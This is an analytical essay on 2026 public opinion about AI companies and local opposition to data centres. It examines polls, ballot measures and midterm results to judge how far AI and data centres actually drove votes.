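Continued use doesn't show that people have accepted AI. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that about three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, which means many of them must be customers of firms they dislike. Some may use AI because their employer bought it, some because they find it useful, and some because they think refusing would make no difference. Only the last group is resigned, and usage figures can't distinguish it from the others. Pollsters could look for this group by asking users whether they would stop if everyone else did.

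### Data centres

Americans have acted in much larger numbers against data centres. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a website's count of at least 268 local opposition groups in 37 states, organising more than 300,000 people. That averages over 1,100 people per group, so the total probably includes many who have only signed up online. More than 530 counties and municipalities have responded by restricting or banning data centres, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

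Opinion moved faster on data centres than on any other question about AI. In a poll for Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks energy projects, 42% opposed a data centre in their area and 43% supported one. A year later, 75% were opposed, and 61% of all respondents were strongly opposed, according to Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'*. The sample was 2,045 registered voters in mid-August, according to TechRadar, so chance can't explain the 33-point rise. Opposition is lower when a pollster asks about data centres anywhere in the country. In a New York Times and Siena University poll in early September, 61% of likely voters opposed building them in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

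Much of this opposition has little to do with fear of AI. Two surveys recorded people's reasons:

| Reason | Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), August | TechRadar (New York Times/Siena), September |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, including water | 28% | 32% |
| Local quality of life, communities or resources | 15% | 21% |
| Cost of electricity and water | 10% | Not reported |
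| Distrust or dislike of AI | 13% | 18% |

In the August survey of 1,000 adults, respondents explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. Distrust of AI was a minority reason in both surveys, and a data centre that drained a town's water would be unpopular whatever its computers were used for. Fear of AI may still make people less willing to put up with the noise and the bills. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one.

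Residents can also do more about data centres than about other AI issues. A county board can refuse a permit, its members live nearby, and everyone can see whether the building goes up. Ruth may doubt that a letter to her senator would change how OpenAI tests its agents, but she could reasonably expect a crowded zoning meeting to influence the board. Protest is concentrated on data centres, as would be expected if people act when they think action works. But data centres also cause local harm, which would bring people to meetings anyway, so this pattern doesn't prove the theory.

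### The midterm elections

On 3 November, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and restrictions passed in all but one. The average margin was 49 percentage points (Trish, 2026, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*), or roughly 75% to 25%, which is almost exactly what Heatmap Pro's poll would predict. The places that voted were not typical, however, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

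Support crossed party lines. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that 77% voted for a ban in strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, and 82% did in strongly Democratic Alhambra, California. Voters in 11 Ohio municipalities approved outright bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where construction had already begun. Local leaders argued that restrictions would cost the town revenue.

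These votes are the best evidence that opposition to AI infrastructure goes beyond what people tell pollsters. They are weaker evidence of opinion on AI policy, since no one could vote for safety testing or incident reporting.

It is harder to tell how much AI influenced the races for Congress. The answer varies enormously with the question:

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (NBC News exit poll) | Data centres were a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
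| Navigator Research, October | AI is one of the five most important issues for the president and Congress | 21% |
| Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Cygnal) | AI is what drove their vote | 1% |

Truthout describes the exit-poll question as covering both data centres and AI, while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. Either way, the 56% is less impressive than it looks, because voters could call any number of issues "major" without ranking them. According to CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found AI last on its list of what had driven people's votes.

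CBS News also reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this doesn't independently confirm the NBC figure. Both broadcasters, the Associated Press and several other outlets use the same survey by the research firm SSRS, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. The survey includes tens of thousands of voters, so chance hardly affects its national results, but the wording of a question affects the results that every outlet reports.

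Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in the race for governor of Texas. Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia on similar platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Before the vote, a memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee called data centres an "anchor" around the neck of Brown's opponent, Jon Husted. The memo is some evidence that the issue was a liability for him, because the party had no reason to exaggerate the problem to itself.

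The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after taking party, ideology and demographics into account. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's position. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of likely voters trusted Republicans more on data centres and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference well within the margin of error, so Democrats had no clear advantage on the issue two months before the election. Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, and most of them still voted Republican.

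Mother Jones reports that, in Economist/YouGov polling, the share of people living within about a mile of a data centre who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54% in May to 61% in October, while the national share rose from 53% to 55%. But such polls include few people who live that close. With 300 of them in each survey, chance alone could produce a change of about 8 points, so the 7-point rise doesn't support the article's headline about voters leaving the Republicans "in droves".

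President Trump's unpopularity explains more of the result. CBS News reported that his approval rating was 38% in early exit polls. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that roughly four in ten voters said they were voting to express opposition to him. About half of voters under 30 were angry about the state of the country, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over. This general anger may account for some of the anger about AI that Gallup found among the young.

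Polls released after the election can also make AI look more decisive than it was. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), a press release of 23 November, reported that voters wanted to pause sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, but people can want a policy without basing their vote on it. Cygnal's respondents hardly mentioned AI as a reason for their vote, yet they put AI companies and data centres among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

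Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek discussion that voters were angry because the world felt "less and less in their control", not because of any one thing AI had done. This is one adviser's impression, but it connects anger to powerlessness, a link few polls on AI have tried to measure, and it suggests that feeling powerless doesn't always stop people from acting.

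Researchers could learn more from the local votes than from exit polls. They could compare the swing to Democrats in towns that voted on data centres with the swing in neighbouring towns that faced similar projects but had no measure on the ballot. A larger swing or higher turnout in the towns with a measure would suggest that being able to act on the issue directly brings worried people to the polls.
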